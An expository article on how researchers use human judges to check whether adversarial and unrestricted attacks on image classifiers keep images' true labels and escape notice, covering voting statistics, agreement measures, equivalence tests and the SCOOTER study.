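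Starting from correctly classified images also avoids counting the classifier's existing mistakes as successes of the attack. "Fine-grained Synthesis" tested its images on a certified ImageNet classifier, whose accuracy was 63.1 per cent on clean images and 37.8 per cent on noise-edited ones. The classifier therefore misclassified 62.2 per cent of the edited images, but it had already misclassified 36.9 per cent of the clean ones. The attack accounts for roughly the difference, about 25 percentage points.

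### Choices that change the answer

| Study | Answers per image | What people choose from | Do they see the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 5 | All classes, or "N/A" | There is none |
| *Fine-grained Synthesis* | 3 | A list of possible labels | No |
| Dunn and colleagues | Up to 5 | One named class, or three ways to reject it | Yes, first |
| Brown and colleagues | At least 3 | Four degrees of certainty for each of two classes | No |
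| Kollovieh and colleagues | 60 | Ten classes, or "Other / I don't know" | Yes, but afterwards |

If people cannot answer "none", they have to give every smear a class, and some will choose the intended one by luck. The risk is greater when there are fewer classes to choose from. If five workers guessed independently and at random, half of the meaningless images would get a majority for the intended class when there are two classes, and fewer than one in a hundred would when there are ten. Real guesses are less even, since a faint vertical smear will attract votes for "1" whatever the attacker intended.

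The wording of the "none" option also matters. Kollovieh and colleagues put "other" and "I don't know" in the same answer, so a person who clearly saw a bicycle, which is not a CIFAR-10 class, would choose the same option as a person who saw only a blur. Dunn and colleagues kept these answers separate, so researchers can tell whether an attack made a volcano look like something else or made it unrecognizable. In a simple version of the same idea, the 2015 study asked workers whether the picture showed a digit at all before asking which one.

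Showing people the original first can make the altered image easier to recognise. Someone who has just seen a clear photograph of a deer may recognise the deer in a distorted copy that would otherwise have puzzled them. Kollovieh and colleagues therefore showed the attacked images before the originals. Dunn and colleagues showed the originals first, so they measured whether people who already knew the class thought the edited image still showed it. That is a fair test of the edit, but a driver who passes an altered road sign has no original for comparison. None of these teams tried both orders on the same images, so the size of the effect is unknown.

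Longer lists of classes include some that people do not know. Song and colleagues chose digits and portraits because they expected workers to find CIFAR-10 more ambiguous. Six years later, Kollovieh and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because larger collections contain classes that only experts can tell apart. Their 60 participants got all 50 unaltered photographs right, so ambiguity seems to have been a small problem, at least with that many votes.

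Judges cannot be expected to search through 1,000 classes, so Dunn and colleagues' method of asking them to confirm a single named class is practical. It also makes the question easier. A judge who sees the word "redshank" may accept any similar wading bird, but might be unable to name the bird without help, even in an unaltered photograph. A 90 per cent confirmation rate would therefore be weaker evidence that the images kept their labels than a 90 per cent rate when judges choose from a list of ten digits.

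Sometimes the people and the classifier choose from different lists of classes. The workers for "Fine-grained Synthesis" labelled a picture simply as a cat, but ImageNet has several classes of cat. If an attack makes the classifier switch from "tabby" to "Persian cat", a worker's answer of "cat" can't show whether the new label is wrong. When the researchers tested the certified classifier, they accepted every relevant ImageNet class as correct, so they counted an error only if it labelled the cat as something other than a cat.

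## How many human votes are enough?

Three to five votes per image are usually enough to correct occasional careless answers. They don't fix errors on ambiguous images, because people tend to misread those in the same way, and extra votes can then confirm the wrong class. It also matters whether people vote on the images that seem to fool the classifier, because most of those may be invalid even if 98 per cent of the generator's pictures show the right class.

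### What a majority vote corrects

Suppose that each worker names an image's correct class with probability p = 0.8, and that the workers' errors are independent. Three workers produce a correct majority if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

With five workers, at least three must be right:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)² = 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048 = 0.942.

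Going from one worker to three therefore adds 9.6 percentage points, and going from three to five adds another 4.6.

Voting errors also distort the validity rate, the share of checked images that people confirm. Suppose that 90 per cent of a batch keeps its class, the rest shows one other class, and workers choose between the two. If workers are right 80 per cent of the time, the measured validity rate would be about 74 per cent with one vote per image, 82 per cent with three and 85 per cent with five. Checking more images would not correct this error. Using more accurate workers would reduce it, and with three who are each right 95 per cent of the time, the measured rate would be 89.4 per cent.

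### When everyone makes the same mistake

Now suppose that three quarters of the images are clear, and each worker gets those right 95 per cent of the time. The rest are ambiguous, and only 35 per cent of workers get each one right. The average worker is still right 80 per cent of the time, but voting barely helps.

| Votes per image | Correct majority, independent errors | Correct majority, a quarter of images ambiguous |
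|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.8% |
| Very many | 100% | 75.0% |

On the ambiguous images, each additional vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

Discussion can correct some shared mistakes. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues had five experts review an ImageNet classifier's apparent errors. The experts voted separately on 221 predictions that no earlier panel had reviewed, then discussed every case where the vote was not unanimous. Sometimes one expert had noticed evidence that the other four had missed, and this changed the outcome. For example, the panel accepted "taxi" for a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings after identifying the city from a bridge in the background and finding pictures of the same model of taxi in that city.

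Whether the yellow car was a taxi doesn't depend on votes, but an altered digit's true label may simply be what most people see. A small panel can still misjudge that. If 55 per cent of people read a digit as a 7, most workers on a panel of five will read it as something else about 41 per cent of the time. With 101 workers, this will still happen about 16 per cent of the time. For such an image, reporting the split is more informative than collecting votes until one side wins.

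### Majority or unanimity?

If three workers are each right 95 per cent of the time, all three name the correct class for only 0.95³ = 85.7 per cent of valid images. A unanimity rule would discard the other 14.3 per cent, while a majority rule would discard only 0.7 per cent. With five workers, unanimity would discard 22.6 per cent. But a unanimity rule almost never accepts a wrong class through carelessness alone.

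Brown and colleagues could tolerate losing valid images because attackers in their proposed contest could upload a similar image and try again. But retries also help an attacker with an ambiguous image. If each judge has a 30 per cent chance of accepting it, all three judges on a panel will accept it 2.7 per cent of the time. Each team could make up to ten attacks a day. If a team submitted similar images 70 times in a week, with fresh judges each time, the chance of at least one acceptance would be about 85 per cent. The defender's right to appeal is therefore an important safeguard. The rules also protected attackers by requiring the review board to confirm that every rejected image was invalid before a defence could win the prize.

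Researchers who drop disputed images can lose much of their data. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023) required a supermajority for each of 10,668 pairs of images and labels from a public challenge. People reached a clear "yes" or "no" on 61.5 per cent of the pairs, and the other 4,104 had no usable label.

Discarding images can also make a result look stronger than it is. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, tested five programs that make images to expose classifier errors. Two workers judged whether each image was valid, meaning that it showed something in the classifier's domain. The researchers discarded the image if the workers disagreed. For ImageNet, the program Sinvad made 20 misclassified images. The workers agreed on ten and judged six of those valid, and five of the six still showed the original class. The published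 label-preservation rate is therefore 83 per cent (five out of six), but those five images are only 25 per cent of the original 20.

### How precise is a validity rate?

Suppose that people confirm 190 of 200 attacked images, or 95 per cent. Another 200 images from the same attack would probably give a slightly different figure. Wilson's method gives a range for the underlying rate:

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

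Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p̂ = 0.95 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 91.0 to 97.3 per cent. It extends further below 95 per cent than above it because the rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. For Sinvad's five out of six, the interval runs from 44 to 97 per cent.

Kollovieh and colleagues' groups of 50 generated pictures also have wide intervals, from 56 to 81 per cent with the attack and from 84 to 98 per cent without it. The intervals do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size remains uncertain.

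The n in the formula must be the number of images. If five people vote on each of 200 images, there are 1,000 votes, and it is tempting to set n to 1,000. With 95 per cent of the votes in favour, that would narrow the interval to 93.5 to 96.2 per cent. But the votes on one image are not independent data, because an unreadable picture will lose all five. If ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same image, then N images with m votes each carry about as much information as

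Nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 votes count as about 333. With ρ = 1, they count as 200, one for each image.

Votes from the same worker may also be dependent. Song and colleagues gave each worker ten images at a time, so one careless person could affect ten results. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) describes a resampling method that accounts for both images and workers. It draws images at random from the dataset with replacement, so the same image can appear more than once. For each image, it then draws workers, also with replacement, from those who rated it. Researchers can repeat this thousands of times, record the validity rate each time, and use the middle 95 per cent of those rates as an interval.

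Labels depend on each other most when one answer covers many images. In *Defuse*, Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021) group similar misclassified images and have an annotator give each group a single label. They then draw sets of 256 images from the group to retrain and test the classifier. This saves a lot of work, but if the annotator is wrong, every image in the group gets the wrong label. Each group therefore counts as roughly one observation when calculating a validity rate.

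With a fixed budget, researchers have to choose between more votes per image and more images. More votes reduce errors in each image's label, while more images narrow the confidence interval. When the true rate is near 95 per cent, about 200 images give a margin of three percentage points, but a margin of one point takes about 1,800. In *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) faced a similar choice when planning to test whether people notice alterations. They had no earlier estimate of the effect size, so they planned a large trial for each of three attacks. Each trial would use 6,000 images with at least ten ratings apiece. Each person would rate 100 images, so a trial needed 600 people, plus 90 to allow for poor data. They expected the results to show that later studies could be much smaller.

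### Agreement beyond chance

Workers can agree by luck, especially when there are few classes. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. Suppose that each image gets n votes, and nᵢⱼ of the votes on image i are for class j. The share of pairs of workers who agree on image i is

Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / ( n(n − 1) ).

A vote of five to nil gives 1, four to one gives 0.6, and three to two gives 0.4. Let P̄ be the average of Pᵢ over all images, and let pⱼ be the share of all votes that went to class j. The agreement expected by chance is Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ², and

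κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If P̄ is 0.8 and the votes are spread evenly over the classes, kappa is 0.78 with ten classes but 0.60 with two.

Krippendorff's alpha is similar:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between votes on the same image, and Dₑ is the disagreement one would expect after shuffling all the votes among the images. It allows a different number of votes for each image, which suits procedures like Dunn and colleagues', where up to five judges assess an altered picture. For ratings on a scale, it can also treat a near miss as less serious than opposite answers.

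Both measures can be misleading when nearly every answer is the same. Riccio and Tonella's workers assessed 100 altered digits from a program called DLFuzz. Both workers accepted 99 as digits, and they disagreed about one. Raw agreement is 99 per cent, but kappa is about −0.005, because two people who almost always answer "valid" would agree just as often by chance. For another program's pictures of house numbers, both workers accepted 46, both rejected 30, and they disagreed on 24. Raw agreement is lower, at 76 per cent, but kappa is higher, at about 0.51. A study should therefore publish the vote counts alongside kappa.

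Voters may all agree that a picture meant to show a 5 now shows a 1, so high agreement does not prove that an attack is valid.

### Weighting workers by reliability

A majority vote treats every worker alike. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model that estimates how reliable each person is, originally in order to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets it out, each worker m has a confusion matrix with entries

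h(m, k, c) = Pr( worker m answers k | the true class is c ).

If πc is the share of images in class c, and the workers answer k₁, …, k_M, then

Pr( c | k₁, …, k_M ) ∝ πc · h(1, k₁, c) · h(2, k₂, c) · … · h(M, k_M, c).

Suppose that a digit is equally likely to be a 7 or a 1. One worker, who is right 95 per cent of the time, answers "7". Two others, who are right 60 per cent of the time, answer "1". The odds in favour of 7 are

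(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.4 / 0.6)² ≈ 8.4,

so the model gives 7 a probability of 89 per cent, although the majority said 1. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows that taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote. In this example, the reliable worker's vote has about seven times the weight of each of the others.

The matrix can also record which labels a worker tends to confuse. If a worker calls half of all 7s "1" but almost never calls a 1 "7", that worker's answer of "7" is much stronger evidence than an answer of "1".

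Researchers do not know the matrices or the true classes in advance, so they estimate them together by a method called expectation–maximisation:

1. They use the votes to make a first guess at each image's class.
2. They estimate each worker's matrix and the class shares from those guesses.
3. They use the formula to recalculate the probability of each class for each image.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until the fit barely improves.

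Most labelling studies of attacked images collect too few answers per worker to fit the full model, which gives each worker a confusion matrix. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), a matrix for L classes has L(L − 1) free parameters. That is 90 for the ten digits, and a worker who labels ten images supplies only ten answers. The simplest version of the model needs one reliability figure per worker, which is more practical but loses information about which classes each worker tends to confuse.

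The model also assumes that, given an image's true class, workers make errors independently and their answers don't depend on anything else about the image. Ambiguous images violate this assumption. In the earlier example with a quarter of the images ambiguous, the average worker is right 80 per cent of the time. If five such workers unanimously choose one of two equally common classes, the model gives odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, that they are right. The actual odds are about 20 to 1. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a simplification that has nevertheless proved very useful. For attacked images, the model can reduce the influence of careless workers but not the ambiguity of the images.

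### Which images should people check?

Suppose a generator makes 10,000 pictures, and 2 per cent of them show the wrong class. The classifier labels those 200 pictures correctly, so its labels differ from the intended classes. It also misclassifies 1 per cent of the other 9,800, or 98 pictures. Of the 298 apparent attacks, 200 (67 per cent) are invalid.

If people checked a random sample of the generator's output, they would find about 98 per cent of it valid. That figure is a poor guide to how many attacks are valid, because comparing the classifier's answer with the intended class selects every picture that the generator got wrong. People must therefore check the images that fooled the classifier, as Song and colleagues did.

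If g is the generator's error rate and e is the classifier's error rate on correctly drawn pictures, the share of apparent adversarial examples that are invalid is g / (g + (1 − g)e). This share rises as the classifier improves.

| Classifier's error rate on correctly drawn pictures | Apparent attacks | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,180 | 17% |
| 1% | 298 | 67% |
| 0.1% | about 210 | 95% |

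Even without an attacker, the same selection can make doubtful labels common among a classifier's apparent mistakes when they are rare in the whole dataset. Vasudevan and colleagues compared a classifier's answers with ImageNet's improved labels, which allow several correct classes per image. The classifier agreed with the labels 96.3 per cent of the time and made 676 apparent mistakes. Experts concluded that in 298 of these, or 44 per cent, the classifier was right, the image was unclear or the original label was at fault.

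In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used a generator to make 100 digits. They kept the 99 that the classifier read as intended, then altered the generator's codes step by step until the classifier's answer changed. With larger steps, this worked for 96 of the 99 digits. Two workers assessed each result and judged 67 of the 96 valid, but only 42 still showed the intended digit. Wrongly drawn starting pictures probably explain few of these failures, because the classifier had read all 99 as intended. A more likely explanation is that the search stopped whenever the answer changed, including when the picture had become a different digit.

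*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) provides direct evidence that attacks on better classifiers are more often invalid. The researchers bent the strokes of handwritten digits until a classifier made an apparent error. They tested one classifier with 99.1 per cent accuracy and another with 84.3 per cent, then showed people 90 misclassified images from each. People no longer saw the original digit in 21 of the images for the better classifier and 8 for the weaker one, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.014). The search also had to move slightly further from a standard digit to fool the better classifier, which may have contributed to the difference. Only one person judged each image, so some of the 29 rejections may be mistakes.

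### Is the classifier usually at fault?

In an appendix, Song and colleagues argue that when the classifier disagrees with the generator's intended class, the classifier is more likely to be wrong. They begin with a random matrix W that turns m inputs into n outputs. Its entries are independent and no larger than K in size. If no input changes by more than ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average change per output is at most

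4εK √( m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n ) + εKm.

The m log 2 term comes from the 2ᵐ extreme cases the proof must cover, in which every input moves up or down by the full ε. The limit falls with fewer inputs or more outputs, so it is lower for a generator, which turns a short code into many pixels, than for a classifier, which turns many pixels into a few class scores. With a code of 128 numbers, 784 pixels, ten classes and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 144εK for the generator and 1,613εK for the classifier. Song and colleagues infer that a small change to the code is more likely to change the classifier's output than what the picture shows.

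They describe the assumptions as strong and say that they have not rigorously proved the step from matrices to neural networks. In a trained generator, the pixels of a stroke move together, so the entries are unlikely to be independent. The result also compares two upper limits, and the classifier's actual change may be far below its limit. A small average change per pixel also doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its class, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with their altered 3.

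Song and colleagues' argument has another gap. It covers changes to a picture that starts out correct, but 200 of the 298 apparent attacks in the example were invalid pictures from the start. Whether the classifier is usually at fault depends on the two error rates, which the numbers of inputs and outputs do not determine. A strong attack makes it more plausible that the classifier is usually at fault. If a search could fool the classifier on 90 per cent of the correctly drawn pictures without changing their class, the 200 invalid ones would make up only about 2 per cent of the apparent attacks.

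Riccio and Tonella's study shows that that condition can fail badly. Sinvad also alters a generator's code, and two workers agreed that 67 of its pictures looked like real house numbers. All 67 were meant to show a 5, but only about six still did. Sinvad does not keep its changes as small as the argument requires, so this result is not a strict test of the argument.

Song and colleagues' results support their conclusion on average, since workers confirmed most of the digits made to fool the certified classifiers. The 1s are an exception, because the interval for their validity rate is 45 to 51 per cent for one classifier. That classifier was therefore wrong about only around half of them, although the numbers of inputs and outputs were the same for every digit.

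## Do people notice that the image has been altered?

People usually notice that an image has been altered. In SCOOTER, the most thorough experiment on this question, participants rated altered images as clearly less real than untouched photographs for every attack tested. These ratings do not measure whether the images kept their labels. If an attacker turns the sky behind a bird orange, most people will see that something is wrong with the sky but still recognize the bird.

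People can recognise the class of attacked pictures and still judge many of them to be fake. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, people assigned the intended class to 99.2 per cent of the attacked pictures, but judged more than a quarter of the pictures from the same attacks to be fake.

### Real-or-fake tests

An attacker can fool almost any classifier by raising the perturbation budget far enough, but the images then start to look damaged. To find out whether their generated digits looked better than such images, Song and colleagues raised the budget of a conventional attack until it fooled each of their two certified classifiers about as often as their own attack did. This took budgets of 0.31 and 0.2. They then paired each attacked image with a random digit from the dataset and asked people to pick out the attacked one, so someone who guessed would be right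 half the time.

| Classifier under attack | Correct picks, conventional attack | Correct picks, generated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Certified limit of 35.0% | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Certified limit of 5.8% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The generated digits were harder to spot, but judges still picked them out 76.8 per cent of the time, far more often than chance. If judges guessed whenever they didn't recognise the fake, they recognised about 54 per cent of the generated digits. The same calculation gives 86 per cent for the conventional attack on that classifier.

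The comparison did not include digits generated without an attack, so these figures don't show how much of the strangeness came from the attack and how much from the generator.

"Fine-grained Synthesis" did include such a control group. Workers saw 2,400 real photographs, 2,400 generated pictures without an attack, and 2,400 pictures from each of two attacks. They judged 74.7 per cent of the unattacked generated pictures to be real, compared with 74.3 per cent after the attack on fine detail and 70.8 per cent after the attack on broader style.

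With groups of this size, the 0.4-point drop for fine detail could easily be chance. A 3.9-point drop for style would occur by chance only about once in 400 experiments if the pictures were independent, so the style attack probably made some pictures look less real.

The paper claims more than this. It says people find the attacked pictures "indistinguishable from natural images". Supporting that claim would require the share of real photographs that workers called real. Workers rated 2,400 real photographs, but the paper doesn't report that share. If it was 75 per cent, workers could not tell the generator's pictures from photographs at all, whereas 98 per cent would mean they had caught many of the fakes. The published numbers show that the attack did little to make the generator's pictures look less real.

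Fazlija and colleagues reviewed the human studies of unrestricted attacks and concluded that none offered statistically significant insights into whether people notice the changes. That seems too harsh, given the figures above. They also complain, with better reason, that most of these studies lack at least one basic part of a reproducible online experiment, such as attention checks or a calculation of how many participants were needed.

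### Screening the participants

SCOOTER participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. They had to pass three checks, and those who failed received partial pay.

Participants first took a colour vision test, because many unrestricted attacks change colours. Someone who cannot see a colour change will rate the image as real and make the attack seem subtler than it is. The test showed five patterns of coloured dots, four of which hid a digit, and anyone who made a mistake was excluded. Many failed, although Prolific had already filtered out people who reported colour blindness. The researchers suspect that some were careless, since many of those who failed never chose "I don't see a digit" for the empty pattern.

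Participants then read a short explanation of what counts as a modified image and looked at six pairs of pictures. To pass, they had to identify the modified picture in at least five pairs, which someone guessing would do about 11 per cent of the time. The researchers had made the modified pictures by hand with an online photo editor, rather than with any of the attacks, so that the practice would not train people to recognise a particular attack.

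Such a strict test may select people who are unusually good at spotting changes. To check whether this mattered, the researchers let seven people with four correct answers take part in one experiment but left them out of the main results. Including them would have changed the average rating of altered images only slightly, from −1.674 to −1.650.

Finally, the main task had six attention checks scattered through it. Three were badly corrupted pictures that participants had to rate as modified, and three were pictures with a written instruction on them to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two or more was excluded.

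For the first attack, the researchers invited 128 people. Of these, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the picture pairs, 5 failed the attention checks, and 16 left early or had technical problems, leaving 74. Across all six attacks, 346 people passed every check. A study of one attack with 50 participants costs about £215, so the researchers also tried an AI model as a cheaper judge.

### What the participants rated

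Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from a single attack, in random order, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fazlija and colleagues had planned a slider with 201 positions in their 2024 prototype. They wanted graded answers because yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish an attack that convinces people completely from one that barely does.

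The real photographs came from a pool of 2,966 ImageNet pictures. The researchers chose pictures that the classifier identified correctly and with high confidence, then removed by hand those with watermarks, coloured borders, filters or other signs of editing. Without this step, participants could have been right to call some of the "real" photographs modified. The step also left the real photographs cleaner than ImageNet as a whole, which probably made the altered images a little easier to spot.

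All the attacks targeted one classifier, a ResNet-50 (a widely used type of neural network) with adversarial training against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. An attack on it usually has to make changes larger than that. Three of the attacks change colours:

- SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the picture and leaves its brightness alone.
- cAdv is Bhattad and colleagues' recolouring network, and it mostly added patches of strong colour.
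- NCF, short for Natural Color Fool, divides the picture into regions and recolours each one using colours collected from real scenes. In practice it often tinted the entire image.

The other three use diffusion models:

- DiffAttack changes a compressed code for the picture while trying to preserve its structure. It tended to alter edges in the background, smooth out textures and garble written text.
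- AdvPP draws an image x at random from a distribution proportional to p(x | wrong class) × p(x | original). The first factor favours images that the classifier gets wrong, and the second favours plausible variations on the original. The results had slightly sharper edges and some warped backgrounds.
- ACA searches among images that the diffusion model could plausibly produce. Its results were effectively new pictures, which resembled the originals only vaguely.

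The researchers expected the diffusion attacks to be harder to notice, because diffusion models can make very realistic pictures.

### From ratings to a gap

Researchers want to estimate the gap between the average rating of real photographs and that of altered images. They can't treat every rating as a separate piece of evidence, because the ratings are not independent. A suspicious participant gives low ratings to everything, and a badly lit photograph gets low ratings from everyone who sees it.

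A linear mixed-effects model allows for this. A simple version is

rating = b + d·r + uₚ + vᵢ + error,

where r is 1 for a real photograph and 0 for an altered image. The term uₚ is participant p's general tendency to trust or distrust pictures, and vᵢ is the tendency of image i to look real or modified. The gap is d, which the model estimates together with its standard error s, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from one experiment to the next. Participants saw different random selections of images, so without these extra terms a difference between people or pictures could pass for an effect of the attack.

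### How to show that two things look the same

An ordinary significance test cannot support the claim that an attack is imperceptible, because it is designed to look for a difference. If the test finds no significant difference, the attack may be very subtle, or the experiment may have had too few participants to detect one.

Fazlija and colleagues therefore used two one-sided tests, a standard method for showing that a difference is too small to matter. Let D be the true gap between real and altered images. The method works as follows:

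1. Choose a tolerance, here 0.2 rating points in either direction.
2. Suppose that altered images look more real than photographs by more than the tolerance, so that D is below −0.2. Calculate (d + 0.2)/s. A large positive value is strong evidence against this supposition.
3. Suppose instead that photographs look more real by more than the tolerance, so that D is above 0.2. Calculate (d − 0.2)/s. A large negative value is strong evidence against this one.
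4. Convert each value into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to equivalence if the true gap sat exactly at the limit.
5. Conclude that the two kinds of image are equivalent only if both p-values are below 0.05.

Suppose that an attack produces a gap of 0.08. The conclusion then depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the experiment grows.

| Standard error | p-value, ordinary test for a difference | p-value, lower limit | p-value, upper limit | Conclusion |
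|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.003 | 0.12 | Undecided |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | below 0.001 | 0.008 | Equivalent |
| 0.02 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | Equivalent, with a small difference |

The small experiment finds neither a difference nor equivalence, but the large one finds both because it can detect a real difference that is well within the tolerance.

An attack that fails the equivalence test is therefore not necessarily visible. Fazlija and colleagues write as though the failed tests themselves show that people rate real images higher by more than the tolerance, but a small experiment on an excellent attack could also fail. The evidence for their conclusion is the size of the upper-limit p-values. A value of 0.12 is inconclusive, but a value close to 1 means that the estimated gap is far above 0.2. Testing the reverse claim, that the gap exceeds 0.2, would give a p-value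 of one minus the published value.

### Results for the six attacks

| Attack | Fooling rate | Average, real photographs | Average, altered images | Gap | p-value, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | 0.921 | −1.063 | 1.98 | 1.000 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.919 | −1.674 | 2.59 | 1.000 |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.029 | −1.687 | 2.72 | 1.000 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.000 | −1.386 | 2.39 | 1.000 |
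| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.587 | −0.519 | 1.11 | 1.000 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.715 | −1.155 | 1.87 | 1.000 |

Even AdvPP, the hardest attack to notice, has a gap more than five times the tolerance. Since all six p-values round to 1.000, the reverse test would give a p-value below 0.001 for each attack. The lower-limit p-values are all below 10⁻²², so there is no sign that people found any attack's images more real than photographs.

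The researchers later tested a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, with 50 more people. It builds its images against a group of other classifiers, without access to the one it is meant to fool, and is designed to keep the changes small. It succeeded on only 108 of the 2,966 photographs. Real photographs averaged 0.487 and altered ones −0.518, a gap of 1.01. The upper-limit p-value was 0.99985, so the reverse test gives 0.00015. That figure implies a standard error of about 0.22 and a 95 per cent interval for the gap of roughly 0.6 to 1.4.

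With gaps this large, the exact tolerance matters little, but the method used to set it at 0.2 has weaknesses. The figure comes from simulations that drew 50 million groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments. The widest range of averages for real photographs was 0.748 to 1.114, around an overall average of 0.921. But two of the experiments had only 61 participants to draw from, so any two groups of 50 shared most of their members, and fresh groups would vary more. The method also measures how much ratings fluctuate, which doesn't show how large a gap would make a guard or a website moderator suspicious. For the three colour attacks, the researchers derived the tolerance from the same data they then tested.

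AdvPP and NCF are the extremes. AdvPP's images scored between "unsure" and "probably modified", but it fooled the classifier on only 8 per cent of the photographs. NCF fooled it on 92 per cent, but most people could see that its images were altered. On the project's website, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues call the changes that unrestricted attacks make "obvious to humans", which fits NCF much better than AdvPP.

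The researchers conclude that an attack's success against the classifier does not correlate with how well it escapes notice, but their table suggests that more successful attacks may be easier to notice. The rank correlation between fooling rate and gap is 0.71 for the original six attacks and 0.82 with the seventh included. Seven attacks are too few to establish a rule, and ACA is an exception, with the third-highest fooling rate of the original six but the second-smallest gap. A trade-off is still plausible, because a classifier trained to ignore small changes will be fooled mostly by larger ones.

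The results only moderately supported the hypothesis about diffusion models. AdvPP and ACA had the smallest gaps of the six attacks, but SemanticAdv, the oldest and simplest, did better than DiffAttack.

The average rating of the real photographs also varied, from 1.029 in the NCF experiment to 0.587 in the AdvPP experiment, although the photographs came from the same pool. This may be partly because different people took part in each experiment. The researchers think that subtler attacks made participants doubt everything they saw. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments also took longer, about 23 minutes on average compared with 18 or 19 in the others. An altered image's average rating is therefore hard to interpret without the average for the real photographs in the same experiment, and even the difference between the two is only a rough way to compare attacks.

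The averages also don't show whether people missed the alterations in some individual images. AdvPP produced so few successful images that each received about ten ratings, enough for a preliminary check of the best ones. NCF's images received fewer than two ratings each.

### How far the result carries

The participants knew to look for modifications. The study's title was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and the instructions named unnatural colours and unusually sharp edges as signs of modification. Half of the images were altered, and participants could earn a place on a leaderboard by rating more images correctly. A driver passing a road sign, or someone scrolling through a social network, is much less alert. But the main task showed each image on its own, and most changes would have been easier to find with the original beside it.

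The instructions also count an ordinary photo filter as a modification, so a rating of "definitely modified" can mean that the picture just looks filtered, and few people would take that for an attack.

Another limit is that every image had to fool the same robust classifier. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that their images from cAdv and NCF looked more heavily altered than the samples in the original papers on those attacks. Those papers may have shown their best-looking examples, or the robust classifier may have forced the attacks to make stronger changes. If the classifier was the reason, the same attacks might be harder to notice when they only have to fool an ordinary classifier.

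The researchers tried to address this by testing the images from the six attacks on four ordinary classifiers. They found almost no relation between how real an image looked to people and how many of the four it fooled, with rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08. They take this as evidence that their result is not specific to one classifier. But these images had all been made to fool the robust classifier, so the test cannot show how visible the changes would be in images made to fool a weaker classifier.

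The sample was also young, with a median age of 29, and included a disproportionate number of South Africans. Ratings differed somewhat between age groups, though not enough to change the overall result. Participants used their own screens, so some saw the images in finer detail than others.

### Did the altered images keep their class?

SCOOTER cannot answer this, because participants rated only how modified an image looked, and none of the follow-up analyses in the appendices asked people what it showed. The four ordinary classifiers offer an indirect clue, at least for two of the attacks. This is the share of images to which each classifier still gave a correct label:

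| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-L | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 98.9% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| After NCF | 65.6% | 91.6% | 91.4% | 84.7% |
| After ACA | 26.6% | 34.8% | 36.3% | 30.4% |

NCF's changes were the easiest to notice, but two of the classifiers still recognised the object in more than 90% of the images. People could probably still recognise it too, as with the bird under the orange sky. ACA's images looked more real, yet the classifiers usually got them wrong. ACA may be good at fooling classifiers in general. It is also possible that its images, which often showed the main object in an abstract form, no longer showed the original class, in which case some of the classifiers' answers were not errors.

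If the second explanation is right, ACA's changes would be harder to notice than NCF's but would preserve the label less often. Researchers could settle this by asking people to name what they see in the altered images, which Fazlija and colleagues have published along with the ratings.

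## Can a model or an image metric replace human judges?

In the studies that compared them with people, neither vision models nor image metrics were reliable enough to replace human judges. OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to flag about 70 per cent of the images from AdvPP, the subtlest of the six main attacks in SCOOTER. An earlier model, GPT-4, correctly classified 44 per cent of a set of attacked images, while people averaged about 64 per cent. Newer models match human judgements more often, but at least one still classified many objects as baseball bats when people no longer recognised them as bats.

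### What people and models cost

Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a SCOOTER study of one attack costs about £215, or $293. The study collects 5,000 ratings from people, half of them of real photographs, so each rating costs about 6 cents. At June 2025 prices, GPT-4o could rate 2,966 altered images for about $4.90, which is about 0.17 cents per rating, or roughly 35 times less.

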